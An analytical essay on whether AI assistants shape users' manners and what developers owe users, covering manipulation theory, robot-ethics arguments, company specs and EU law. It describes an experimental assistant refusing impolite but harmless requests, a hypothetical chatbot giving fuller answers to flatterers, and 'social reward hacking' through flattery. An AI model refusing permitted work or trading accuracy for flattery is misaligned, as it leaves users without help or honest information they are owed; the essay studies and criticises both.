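*Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) describes manipulation as one of many ways to influence behaviour, along with coercion and rational persuasion. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) also discusses nudging and collects rival definitions of manipulation.

Suppose a chatbot answers "Could you please check this paragraph?" with "Of course, I'd be happy to!" and some corrections, but answers "check this" with the corrections alone. Here is what each kind of influence means and when this chatbot's warmth would count as an example:

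| Kind | Meaning | When the warmth would count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | Any effect on what someone thinks or does, intended or not | Some users become more courteous because of it |
| Rational persuasion | Giving someone good reasons | The chatbot also explains why courtesy is worth the effort |
| Nudging | Deliberately using subtle, non-coercive influences to help people choose better | The developer added it to improve users' manners |
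| Manipulation | Disputed, but usually hidden influence, trickery, or pressure that falls short of coercion | It depends on the definition |
| Coercion | Pressure so strong that nobody could reasonably be expected to resist | Users can't do without the warmth |

When a chatbot replies more warmly to users who say "please", the warmth alone isn't persuasion. It gives users who enjoy it a reason to say "please", but it doesn't show that courtesy to a chatbot is otherwise worthwhile. It also isn't a nudge if the developer added it because warm replies keep people chatting.

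It is also far from coercion. Even Mattel's abandoned speaker, which would have ignored any request without "please", would have left a child free to get up and press the light switch. An assistant would come closer to coercion if a bedridden person relied on it to let in a nurse and it refused to unlock the front door until the person said "please".

Manipulation is the difficult category. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The warm chatbot may well fit this definition, because users would have to send the same request in two tones to notice the difference. If the developer told them about it, the influence would no longer be hidden. But the definition leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative even though they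 are easy to notice.

Other philosophers define manipulation as tricking someone into a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. When a chatbot writes "I'd be happy to!", the phrase suggests that somebody is pleased. A user who says "please" to keep the chatbot happy has been tricked, but one who takes the phrase as a style of writing has not.

A third definition is pressure that falls short of coercion, such as threatening to sulk until a friend gives in. A chatbot that became colder towards curt users would be applying a very mild form of this pressure. It is hard to tell whether the chatbot in the example does this, because the same two replies could be a reward for courtesy or a penalty for curtness. Users who had always received warm replies would probably see a colder one as a penalty.

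Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong, but many think it needs a justification. Anne Barnhill suggests that the feature of an influence people object to often matters more than whether the influence fits a definition. People might object to the warm chatbot because users don't know about the difference, or because its warmth suggests feelings it probably doesn't have. A developer could fix both problems by explaining the difference and using plainer wording, which would leave an influence much like the waiter's smile.

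### The argument that developers are responsible

A developer could be responsible for an effect on users' habits even if it had not manipulated anyone. Being responsible here means having to take the effect into account and be ready to justify it, which is a weaker requirement than being to blame. The argument has four premises:

1. An assistant's responses predictably affect its users' habits.
2. The developer chooses those responses.
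3. The effect matters to the users or to other people.
4. The developer could foresee the effect and avoid it.

Therefore, the developer is responsible for the effect.

One objection to the first premise is that the evidence for it is weak. Most differences in how chatbots respond to tone are too small for users to notice, and no experiment has shown that an assistant's rewards produce a lasting habit. A defender can reply that some design choices do have predictable effects. For example, the robot Pepper's wake words affected how people phrased their orders.

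That reply supports a weaker premise, about how people speak to the machine while using it. For now, the argument applies best to features that users can't miss, such as wake words and commands that fail. It gives developers little reason to worry if a model scores two points higher when users are rude.

One objection to the second premise is that nobody writes a chatbot's replies. A model trained on human conversation may be warmer to courteous users because people are, even if nobody at the company decided that it should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which an algorithm tries out versions of a website and keeps those that hold people's attention. One answer is that the designer is at fault for taking too little care over how the algorithm influences people. Similarly, a developer that could have tested for a difference in warmth and trained it away,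 but didn't, has in effect chosen to keep it.

Some influence on users is part of the design. In Carnegie Council's *What Robots Represent and Why it Matters, with Robert Sparrow*, Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, points out that designing a robot also involves designing its user. For example, factories have to fence people off from industrial robots. Likewise, a smart speaker works only once its owners have learned to say the wake word the company chose.

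One objection to the third premise is that it doesn't matter how an adult words a prompt. This is a good objection if people keep a separate way of speaking for machines. But the effect would matter if it carried over to other people, which is possible but unproven outside short experiments. It could also matter to the users themselves. A person who takes pride in good manners might be dismayed to learn that giving orders to a chatbot for a year had made them curt with their family, even if the family had tolerated it.

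One objection to the fourth premise is that every design influences people somehow. A chatbot has to answer curt requests warmly, coldly or neutrally, and any of these could encourage some habit. Defenders of nudges make the same point about surgeons, who have to tell patients either that 90 percent of people survive an operation or that 10 percent die, or at least mention one figure first.

A developer can't justify making users dependent on praise by saying that any design would have influenced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which Jones is taking a crowded subway train to a job interview. Jones can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

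However, the example doesn't show that Jones is at fault for the ordinary bumps. A developer that considers the likely effects and picks a plain, neutral reply has a good excuse if that reply still makes some people terser. Blame also depends on when the developer could have known about an effect. When Amazon designed the Echo, it may not have anticipated that parents would worry about their children's manners, but it almost certainly knew after they complained publicly.

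Developers and users can both be responsible for the habits users form. This is a reply to anyone who accepts all four premises but rejects the conclusion because users decide for themselves what to type. An adult who knows that an assistant rewards curtness, and is happy to be curt, bears most of the responsibility for the result. Users can't make that decision if they don't know about the reward, and a four-year-old can't be expected to make it at all. The developer's share of the responsibility is therefore larger when the influence is hidden or the user is a child.

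### Kant's dog and Darling's robots

So far, this report has treated rudeness to a machine as a problem only because of its possible effects on users and the people around them. Some philosophers think it can be wrong for other reasons, and their arguments often start from Immanuel Kant's views on animals.

Kant believed that people have no duties to animals, because animals are not rational. But he still thought cruelty to them was wrong. In his example, a man shoots his dog because it is too old to work. The man has not wronged the dog, but he has damaged the humane feelings he needs in his dealings with people. Philosophers call the duty not to be cruel to animals an indirect duty, since it concerns animals but people owe it to someone else.

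In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) applies the argument to robots that people treat as companions. Parents stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet partly because it was expensive, but also because the child might come to see kicking a cat as no different. Darling suggests that society may eventually want to protect such robots by law, much as it protects animals.

Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the argument this way: if we regularly treat lifelike robots badly, we become more likely to treat people badly; we ought to avoid things that make us more likely to treat people badly; so we ought to avoid treating lifelike robots badly.

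Critics object to the first step, the claim about carryover, because people know robots can't suffer. Flattery replies that our moral reactions often occur regardless of what we know. In Darling's workshops, participants played with robotic baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes, and then all refused Darling's instruction to destroy them. Flattery worries that people who repeatedly suppress such reactions will lose them, even when the victim is human.

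This worry is reasonable for robots that squirm or whimper, but less convincing for a smart speaker, which shows no distress when someone says "Alexa, stop", so the user has no sympathy to suppress. *Flattery* also reports that no known study shows that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly. The hostile emails that people wrote after blaming ChatGPT are weak evidence of such an effect, because people wrote them only minutes later, in a very similar task.

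Kant's original argument has the same weakness. *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004) objects that the argument rests on an empirical claim that may be false, and that Kant should have told people not to confuse animals with humans. Similarly, parents could teach a child that Alexa isn't a person, rather than teaching the child to treat it like one.

Svoboda, in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, argues that Kant's warning about animals is more than advice. Kant describes a man who is cold by temperament but still helps others out of duty. If such a man can do everything he owes to other people, then hardening one's feelings makes duty more difficult but does not violate it, and the warning would be only advice on the usual reading. Svoboda thinks Kant based it on a duty to oneself to develop a good character, which the dog's owner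 violates even if he is never cruel to a person.

This version doesn't depend on how anyone later treats other people, but it still assumes that the conduct damages the person's character. Svoboda's principle also concerns unnecessary harm to living things. Extending it to assistants would require explaining how insulting a thing that can't be harmed damages character in the same way.

*Should we be polite to AIs* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, argues that people who blow up at a chatbot are practising being angry, which is bad for them and for whoever they get angry with next. The post mentions people who attacked vending machines so violently that the machines fell on them and killed them. It also considers the comparison with violent video games, which researchers haven't shown to cause real violence. The blogger answers that a gamer plays a character in an invented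 world, while someone swearing at ChatGPT is speaking as themselves.

That is a fair distinction, but it doesn't show that swearing at ChatGPT makes anyone angrier in the long run. The argument also applies only to abuse. When a reader commented that they were neither rude nor polite to AI, the blogger agreed that avoiding insults doesn't require adding "please" and "thank you".

### Vice without virtue

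In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow (2020) uses virtue ethics, which judges an action by the character it expresses. Sparrow argues that only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot dog, so the enjoyment is a vice even if the person never hurts anything that can feel. Sparrow avoids relying on carryover because researchers have argued for decades about whether fantasy affects behaviour, without either side persuading the other.

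Sparrow thinks mistreating a robot dog can be a vice, but he sees nothing admirable in patting one every day and giving it treats. He offers two explanations for this difference. The first is that failure excuses bad intentions less than it diminishes good ones. We judge attempted murder to be nearly as bad as murder, but we don't think a hopelessly bungled attempt to help is nearly as good as helping.

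The second explanation is that virtue requires what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works. A wise person would know that a robot can't benefit from kindness. Cruelty requires no such wisdom, so a person can be truly cruel even to something that can't suffer.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes the asymmetry, arguing that vice takes practical wisdom too, because someone who wants to harm a robot has to know its vulnerabilities. But practical wisdom also includes knowing how to live well, which takes much more than knowing where to hit a robot. A more serious problem is that Sparrow's argument starts from an intuition. Sparrow had not formally tested whether other people share it, but says that audiences at talks seemed to.

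Amazon's Magic Word feature praises children for saying "please" to Alexa. If Sparrow is right, this doesn't make them kind. At best, it is practice for talking to people, who, unlike Alexa, can benefit from kindness, and the practice works only if the habit carries over to those conversations.

Sparrow's argument counts less clearly against ordinary curtness. In one of Sparrow's examples, a man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He is polite to the white one, but orders the black one around brusquely, swears at it and sometimes beats it. Many people would call this racist, in large part because he treats the two differently. If he only gave both of them brusque orders, it would be hard to say what vice he was showing.

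Someone criticized for not saying "please" in "Alexa, lights off" can reply that they are using a tool, and that nobody can be rude to a light switch. An insult denies someone the regard they are due, and a tool is due none. In the Claude conversations from 2026, most users were blunt but hardly any were rude, so this defense applies to nearly all the missing courtesy. It doesn't apply to a child who calls a speaker "you stupid thing", because people don't usually try to humiliate their tools.

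van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, go further and argue that courtesy to a chatbot can itself be wrong. Politeness is one of the ways people show that they accept each other as moral equals. A chatbot can't return that recognition, so someone who treats it as an equal fails to respect their own dignity.

This concern may be reasonable for someone who defers to a chatbot or apologises to it, but it seems exaggerated for a routine "please". Van der Rijt and colleagues say that recognising another person's standing has value only when it is genuine. Most people who type "please" to a chatbot are probably following a routine and may not be recognising anyone's standing. In Knight's *Should you be polite to artificial intelligence?*, a social robotics researcher compares politeness to AI with driving a car carefully and having it serviced. A car benefits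 from servicing in a way that a chatbot doesn't benefit from "please", but neither habit seems degrading.

Miyahara and Shimizu make a more modest argument in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*. They consider Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and that Google should respect its wishes. In their view, people who automatically take a chatbot's requests for better treatment as seriously as a colleague's show too much compassion and lack the practical wisdom to tell real companionship from an imitation. This view is compatible with thanking a chatbot.

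All these arguments assume that current assistants have no feelings. If that is wrong, the assistants themselves could give people a reason to be considerate. On that assumption, the arguments against abusing a machine depend on evidence to different degrees:

| Argument | Why abusing a machine is bad | Empirical claim it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darling, Flattery | It makes people more likely to mistreat others | Conduct towards machines carries over to people |
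| Love of All Wisdom | It makes people angrier | Venting at a machine strengthens the tendency to get angry |
| Svoboda's reading of Kant, extended to machines | It violates a duty to develop a good character | The abuse damages the abuser's character |
| Sparrow | It expresses a vice | None about later behaviour |

A long trial that found no carryover would therefore undermine the first argument but not Sparrow's. If Sparrow is right, though, developers can do less, because a cruel person is still cruel even if they never meet a robot.

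### A courtesy feature nobody asked for

Google turned on Pretty Please for adults as well as children, so someone who had bought a speaker to set timers might suddenly hear it praise their manners.

Google didn't ask its customers before it began encouraging better manners by praising them for saying "please". This is hardly manipulation, because the praise is obvious and a timer starts with or without the word. But Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that manipulating people for their own good is disrespectful because it doesn't treat them as free to choose their own goals. A milder version of that complaint applies to Google, even though its influence is open.

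Google could answer the complaint by showing that the feature benefits people, but there is no evidence of this yet. The feature is easier to defend for young children, because parents already make decisions about their children's manners and can choose whether to use it.

If treating lifelike machines badly makes people worse, the safest policy is to build fewer of them, rather than to build them and protect them from abuse. A smart speaker that thanks its users seems a little more like a person. If people carry habits from machines over to each other, the thanks might teach some courtesy, but might also make shouting at the speaker more harmful.

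For adults, turning the feature on by default was at most a small wrong, and offering it as an option instead would have avoided even that.

### An assistant that makes people terser but clearer

An article in Communications of the ACM suggests that AI could train people to communicate "more clearly, concisely, and politely". These aims can conflict. Suppose a project manager, after a year of using a chatbot, puts the request and the deadline in the first line of every email and no longer writes "I hope you had a good weekend". Some of her colleagues are grateful, while others think she is annoyed with them.

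The chatbot contributed to both changes, but in different ways. It gave better answers to clear requests because they contained the information it needed. Her colleagues need that information too, so what she learned applies to people as well. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, so this influence, which does track them, doesn't qualify.

Her terseness is harder to defend. Leaving out the greeting did her no harm with the chatbot, but a greeting shows goodwill to colleagues. If she hasn't noticed the change, or would regret it, the third premise of the responsibility argument holds.

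The fourth premise is the weak one. The developer could discourage terseness only by making the chatbot respond worse to short requests or complain about them. Either would burden every user, especially people who find typing or speaking difficult, to prevent an effect that nobody has yet shown to last. On present evidence, the developer does nothing wrong by building a chatbot that answers short requests well.

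That could change if the developer learned from its own research that users were becoming curter with people and wished they weren't. The developer would then have a milder remedy than penalising short prompts. When the manager asked the chatbot to check an email to a colleague, the chatbot could point out the missing greeting and let her decide whether to put it back.

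## What developers owe users and what they do now

A developer that accepts responsibility for its assistant's effects on users still has to decide what to do about them. There are five plausible duties:

1. Not rewarding conduct that harms the user or other people.
2. Telling users how their phrasing affects the responses.
3. Measuring the assistant's effects on users over time.
4. Leaving style to the user.
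5. Actively encouraging good habits.

An invented case shows where they conflict. A chatbot gives fuller answers to users who flatter it. Maria asks it to compare two mortgages and gets a correct table of the monthly payments. Her brother Paul starts the same request with "You're a genius" and gets the same table, plus a warning that one of the loans has a large charge for early repayment. Without anyone at the company planning it, the model learned this from human conversation, in which people often take more trouble over someone who is nice to them.

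In tests so far, flattery hasn't reliably improved chatbots' answers. But a future model could give better answers to users who flatter it, and Maria and Paul would find out only if they compared the answers they got.

### Not rewarding harmful conduct

Under this duty, an assistant must not give people better service for behaving in ways that harm themselves or others. The developer has to avoid giving people a reason to behave worse, but doesn't have to improve their manners.

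The best argument for the duty is that developers control the incentive and users mostly can't see it. When users can see it, as the Bloom family could when "zip it" worked and polite requests didn't, responding to it is sensible.

When one wording works better than another, developers should nearly always fix the problem by making the other wording work too. If Amazon had instead made Alexa ignore "zip it", the Blooms would have had no way to turn down the music. Bernays and colleagues found that GPT-4o improved a public statement more for angry supervisors than for neutral ones. The developer should aim to give neutral supervisors the better draft too.

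Fuller answers for everyone use more computing power and take longer to read. Tone can also carry information. Someone who types in capitals that a pan is on fire should get a short answer at once, but if a developer trained its model to ignore tone completely, the model couldn't use the capitals as a sign of urgency.

The duty hardly applies to Paul, whose flattery harms nobody. Maria loses out. A better reason to fix the chatbot is that Maria needs the warning as much as Paul does, whatever either of them said first.

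### Telling users how phrasing affects responses

If Maria knew about the effect of flattery, she could use it. Under this duty, developers must disclose any difference in phrasing large enough to matter. Disclosure would also make the influence visible, which removes one common reason for calling it manipulation.

Anthropic applies a similar test to its own model, Claude. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. But this rule covers deliberate attempts to influence people, and the mortgage chatbot isn't trying to influence Maria.

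OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it argues that more capable AI needs a clear public framework. It rewrote the Spec in October 2026. OpenAI promises that users of its own products will be able to learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour and the reasons for them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the old and new versions.

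But rules about intended behaviour wouldn't help Maria, because the chatbot had no rule to favour flatterers. She would need the results of tests on the actual model. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its models don't yet fully match it. Lauren Treiman, who ran the Ultimatum Game experiments, told Communications of the ACM that people must know how algorithms were created and what biases they have. The biases are the part that matters for how users phrase their requests.

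Disclosure has two practical problems. Most effects of tone are tiny, so a complete list would be long and useless. The effects also differ from one test to the next, as they did for GPT-4o, so published advice could soon be wrong.

Disclosure can also make the original problem worse. If the company announces that flattery brings fuller answers, many more people will flatter the chatbot, and they will be following a rule instead of learning from chance rewards. So a developer should disclose a difference only when it can't quickly remove it. A company that could give everyone the early repayment warning, but published a tip about compliments instead, would have done very little for its users.

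### Measuring effects on users over time

Someone has to look for these differences, and the developer is much better placed to do it than Maria. Suppose flattery adds an average of 20 words to a reply, and reply length has a standard deviation of 150 words. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 900 requests with flattery and 900 without. A company could run them in an afternoon, while a user who sent five requests a day, alternating between the two, would need almost a year.

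That only tests the model, but the duty also covers effects on users, which are harder to measure. The company could give a random half of its users a version without the flattery bonus and check six months later whether the other half complimented the chatbot more. To find out whether that other half also flattered their colleagues more, the company would have to contact users outside the app.

The closest published work by a developer is Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), which analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations for cases in which Claude could undermine users' own judgment about what to believe, value or do. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the potential for such harm appeared to be increasing. Users also rated conversations with this potential higher than others.

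The ratings are the most important result for this duty. A developer that measures its effect on users by asking whether they liked the answer would count some of the worst conversations as successes, presumably including Paul's.

Still, because the study measured only conversations, it can show that Claude said something that might distort a user's judgment, but not that the user's judgment got worse. A rise in the average may also reflect a change in the mix of conversations. The study did not measure manners.

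Following individuals for months would answer these questions but reduce their privacy. A company would have to link each person's conversations, and to learn whether habits carry over from the assistant to other people, it would need to know how users treat their families. Many people would reasonably refuse. The best compromise is probably to recruit paid volunteers for measurements of behavior outside the assistant and to use only totals for everyone else. Volunteers would have agreed to take part, though they may not be typical users.

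Disclosing a study's purpose in advance can also affect its results. Participants who know that researchers are counting compliments will probably give different ones. Researchers usually handle this by explaining the purpose afterwards, and developers could do the same.

### Leaving style to the user

Some users like an assistant to open with a warm sentence, while others have written standing instructions to stop it from doing so. The duty to leave style to the user requires developers to accommodate both, and the best argument for that duty is that neither preference is mistaken.

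OpenAI has moved a long way towards this. The August 2026 version of the Spec included instructions to be warm and to love humanity, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the October version dropped most of the detailed rules on style. OpenAI now deliberately leaves many details of style and personality to users' preferences. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT users could already choose a base style and tone and adjust warmth and the use of emoji by January 2026.

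In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that OpenAI removed kindness and curiosity along with the formatting rules: "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." The objection has some force, because a setting for emoji affects only how a reply looks, while a kind assistant might notice that a user is upset and answer differently. But OpenAI also added "care" as one of the Spec's five core values, which partly replaces kindness in more businesslike terms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

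A more basic difficulty is that AI systems "actively shape and influence our preferences over time", as Hannah Rose Kirk, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Communications of the ACM. Someone may choose the flattering setting because they have spent a year using a flattering chatbot.

In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) developed this into what they call socioaffective alignment. Alignment usually means getting an AI to do what people want. Kirk and colleagues argue that this isn't enough when the AI and the user influence each other, because the AI could satisfy the user by changing what the user wants. They therefore ask how an AI behaves within the relationship it creates with the user.

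"Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" raises three questions about relationships between people and AI. Does the AI serve what a person wants now at the expense of what will be good for them later? Does it respect their ability to decide for themselves? Does time spent with it replace time with other people? The paper also describes "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues such as flattery to get a high rating or meet another short-term goal, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing.

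This is a useful description of the problem, but developers can't use it to decide which of a user's preferences to trust. People's friends, parents and favourite films shape their preferences too, and we don't usually ignore a preference because of where it came from. A practical test would be whether users still want the setting after they learn how it affects them. If people kept the flattering style after reading that it made others less willing to apologise, a developer would have a fairly weak case for overruling them.

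Adapting to users' style can also create the rewards that the first duty rules out. A model might treat Paul's chatty opening as a sign that he likes long answers and Maria's plain request as a sign that she wants a short one. The flattery bonus would then come from an honest attempt to give people what they like.

Under a sensible rule in OpenAI's new Spec, a model that uses its memory of earlier conversations should keep what the user actually said separate from what it has inferred. By that standard, Maria should get short answers only if she has asked for them. Even then, the developer should make sure they include the warning, which is content and not style. The model can return Paul's compliment, but it should give him and his sister the same facts about mortgages.

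Another weakness of style settings is that many people never open them. Most users will get the developer's default style, so the developer still has to choose one even if users can change it.

### Encouraging good habits

The most ambitious duty for developers would be to help users form habits that are good for them. The best argument for it is that people quickly stop trying new ways of asking. In the WildChat logs, the average user had settled on a few after about five chats, and if a much better one existed, most people would probably never find it.

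Zhu and colleagues propose several remedies. Chatbots could show new users sample conversations that vary in how people ask as well as what they ask for. In some, the user would give direct instructions, and in others, the user would work through a problem with the chatbot. If someone later kept asking in the same way for very different tasks, the chatbot could offer to show them another way. A dashboard could also show users how varied their prompts had been and which had worked best.

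Zhu and colleagues did not test any of these. Their main evidence that variety helps is that people whose first few prompts were more varied kept using the chatbot longer. Each increase of 0.01 in the average distance between a user's early ways of asking was associated with about 5 or 6 percent more days of use.

This doesn't show that variety kept them there, because someone who needs a chatbot for coding, letters and advice will ask in more ways and also have more reasons to come back. A family that WildChat counted as one user would also appear to write varied prompts and return often. Even if variety did make people stay, more days of use benefit the company but may not benefit the user. A trial of these proposals should measure whether people get better answers.

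The sample message that Zhu and colleagues suggest poses another risk. It would appear when someone had used the same indirect phrasing for several different tasks, and it would recommend more direct, structured instructions for complex ones. Following that advice may help the user get a spreadsheet right, but it would also mean giving up "could you", a habit they had kept up without any help. A developer could avoid this by recommending structure without commenting on the "could you", since nothing suggests that the phrase is incompatible with structured instructions.

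Zhu and colleagues recognise that a developer should sometimes leave habits alone, because people may have good reasons to keep a routine. For example, they think a model should adapt to its users' established phrasing after a major update, so that users don't have to start again.

#### Paternalism

The usual objection to encouraging good habits is that it is paternalistic, meaning it overrides or steers people's choices for their own good. OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. To avoid paternalism, OpenAI says it wants to put as many instructions as possible at the weakest level, which context alone can override.

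OpenAI's new Spec has a section on strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. If a user has said they want to learn a skill and then asks the model to do the work for them, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between handing over the task and doing it together. But OpenAI also tells the model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

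In one of the Spec's examples, a user who previously asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model simply places the order, because that ignores the earlier request, or if it flatly refuses, because that takes the request too far. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a bit.

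This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, because the user chose the goal. The same approach would work for manners. Users could fairly complain if a chatbot pointed out a missing greeting, unless they had asked it to help them write less curtly.

It is harder to say what the model should do for people who haven't set a goal. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI passage about a user who is about to send an angry email they might later regret. The model can mention that they might regret it and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. That seems right for a single email, but if the model raised the same possibility every week, the user might well feel nagged.

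Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new examples is that many have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake example is open to this criticism, since both wrong answers are clearly wrong. A harder case would be a user who asked for help cutting back on sweets two years ago, has ordered some every Friday since, and has never mentioned the request again.

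Anthropic also leaves the choice of goals largely to the user. It writes in its constitution that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing is engaging. We return to such a person because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. Anthropic accepts forms of reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules, but the two companies take much the same position on this point.

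#### Whose manners

Developers whose assistants teach manners have to choose which manners to teach, because polite requests differ between languages. In Polish, friends can politely ask each other for things with a plain imperative, and a word-for-word translation of "Could you pass the salt?" may sound like a question about ability. Danish has no everyday equivalent of "please", so a feature that listens for that word, like Amazon's Magic Word, would have almost nothing to detect.

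In Brown and Levinson's formula, the weight of an imposition depends partly on the culture. But a company that trains one model for the whole world may not allow for cultural differences. If it rewarded American forms of politeness, it would mildly pressure everyone else to use them, and most of that pressure would fall on people writing in a second language.

OpenAI's new default of following the relevant social and professional norms helps when the model writes something that other people will read. If a user wants an email to a client in Osaka, the model should probably follow the norms of Japanese business letters. The default gives less guidance on how users should address the model itself, since no community has had long enough to settle what counts as rude to a chatbot.

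This is a strong reason to limit the duty to goals that users choose. A Dane who wants to sound more courteous in English can ask for help without anyone having to judge whether Danes in general are rude.

A developer who wants to encourage good habits might have the chatbot tell Paul that compliments aren't necessary. That would be true only if the company has removed the flattery bonus. Otherwise, Paul would be worse off for believing it. If the bonus is gone, one mention could save him some typing, though he may simply enjoy being nice.

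### Answering rudeness and abuse

A developer could try to make users more polite by having its assistant object to impolite requests. Bonfert, Spliethöver and colleagues (2018) tested this in *If You Ask Nicely*, an experiment with 20 adults and a fictional voice assistant called Eliza. Eliza rebuked participants for impolite requests and refused to carry them out. Most participants complied and said "please" significantly more often. Afterwards, though, many said that Eliza had no right to expect politeness, and criticised its attitude or its refusal to help.

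So a refusal can quickly change what adults say to a machine, as operant conditioning would predict. The experiment was very small, and it doesn't show that anyone became more polite to people. The participants' complaints suggest that many would have bought a different assistant if they could. Amazon's advisers had reached a similar conclusion about children.

Rebuking users conflicts with nearly everything else a developer owes them. It penalises people who have difficulty speaking or are using a second language, imposes one culture's idea of courtesy, and withholds help over something that harms nobody. The case against rebuking ordinary curtness seems overwhelming.

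Abuse is different because the user is usually trying to be hostile. In *Should an Agent Be Ignoring It?*, Chin and Yi (2019) had 64 people insult, threaten or swear at three chatbots. One avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one retaliated. Whatever the type of abuse, people felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic chatbot than with the other two.

That is some reason to prefer a calm and sympathetic reply. But Chin and Yi chose these emotions because earlier research had linked them to less aggression, and they measured how people felt, not whether they stopped insulting the chatbot. People who insult a chatbot because a researcher told them to may also react differently from people who are angry with it. An empathetic reply could even reward abuse, if someone learns that swearing is the quickest way to get sympathy.

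Anthropic took another approach in August 2025, when it began letting some Claude models end a conversation. Claude is supposed to do this only if the user asks it to, or in rare, extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive conduct, after attempts to redirect the user have failed. It isn't supposed to do so when someone may be at risk of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new conversation immediately.

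Anthropic's main stated reason for the feature was Claude's possible welfare. The company was very uncertain whether Claude has any welfare to protect, but thought a precaution that took little effort was worthwhile. Improving users' behaviour was not the main aim, and the feature would not be very good at it, since a person can start a new chat within seconds.

Claude can end a conversation when a user is abusive, and that consequence might change how some people write. Anthropic could find out by checking whether users are less abusive in the weeks after Claude ends a conversation with them. The check would need a comparison group, because people are probably at their most abusive just before Claude ends the chat and would calm down somewhat anyway.

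### Whether the companies address habits directly

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about users' habits of relying on AI. OpenAI wants its models to support the skills that users say they want and their relationships with other people, without replacing those relationships. Anthropic wants any reliance on AI to be the kind people would endorse on reflection.

Neither applies this to the way people ask for things. According to 日本時事新聞, none of the Spec's new principles addresses the possibility that a model's responses will gradually change how users phrase requests or talk to each other. The closest is the requirement that the model consider everyone its work affects. That covers a colleague who receives an email the model drafted, but not a colleague who receives an email the user wrote alone after a year of using the model.

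This may be a reasonable choice of priorities. The evidence that chatbots make people less willing to apologise is better than the evidence that they make people curt, and the Spec does address flattery. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists a rule that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. But OpenAI could easily add a sentence about phrasing, for example that the quality and completeness of an answer shouldn't depend on how courteously the user asked. Maria would then have a published standard to point to.

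OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck in the new Spec, so someone could suggest it.

### Whether European law covers gradual habits

The European Union's AI Act is the most obvious law that could apply. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique is intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

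All of these conditions have to hold at once. Here is how they might apply to an assistant that makes its users curter, to the mortgage chatbot, and to a companion chatbot whose developer has designed it to make lonely people feel guilty about leaving:

| Condition | Assistant that makes users curter | Mortgage chatbot | Companion chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Probably not | Doubtful, since nobody designed the bonus | Probably |
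| Impairs an informed decision and changes it | Doubtful, since people rarely decide how to word a request | Possibly, if Maria picks the wrong loan | Possibly, if people stay because of the guilt |
| Significant harm | Very unlikely | Possibly, if the charge is large | Possibly, if people's use is compulsive |

The ban is therefore a poor fit for gradual changes in manners, because it covers decisions, and people act out of habit more or less without deciding. A user who has slowly stopped saying "please" can't point to a moment when the assistant impaired their judgment, and a court would struggle to find that the change was a significant harm.

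The Act may still cover some slow effects. A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that build up over time. A toy that used a child's affection to keep them talking for hours every day might fall under this ban. The preamble also says that ordinary, lawful commercial practices are not in themselves manipulation, so a smart speaker that thanks children for asking nicely would presumably be allowed.

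Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With fines that large, it makes sense for the ban to be narrow. If a developer could be fined that much because its users had become terser, it would have to monitor how they speak far more closely than most users would want.
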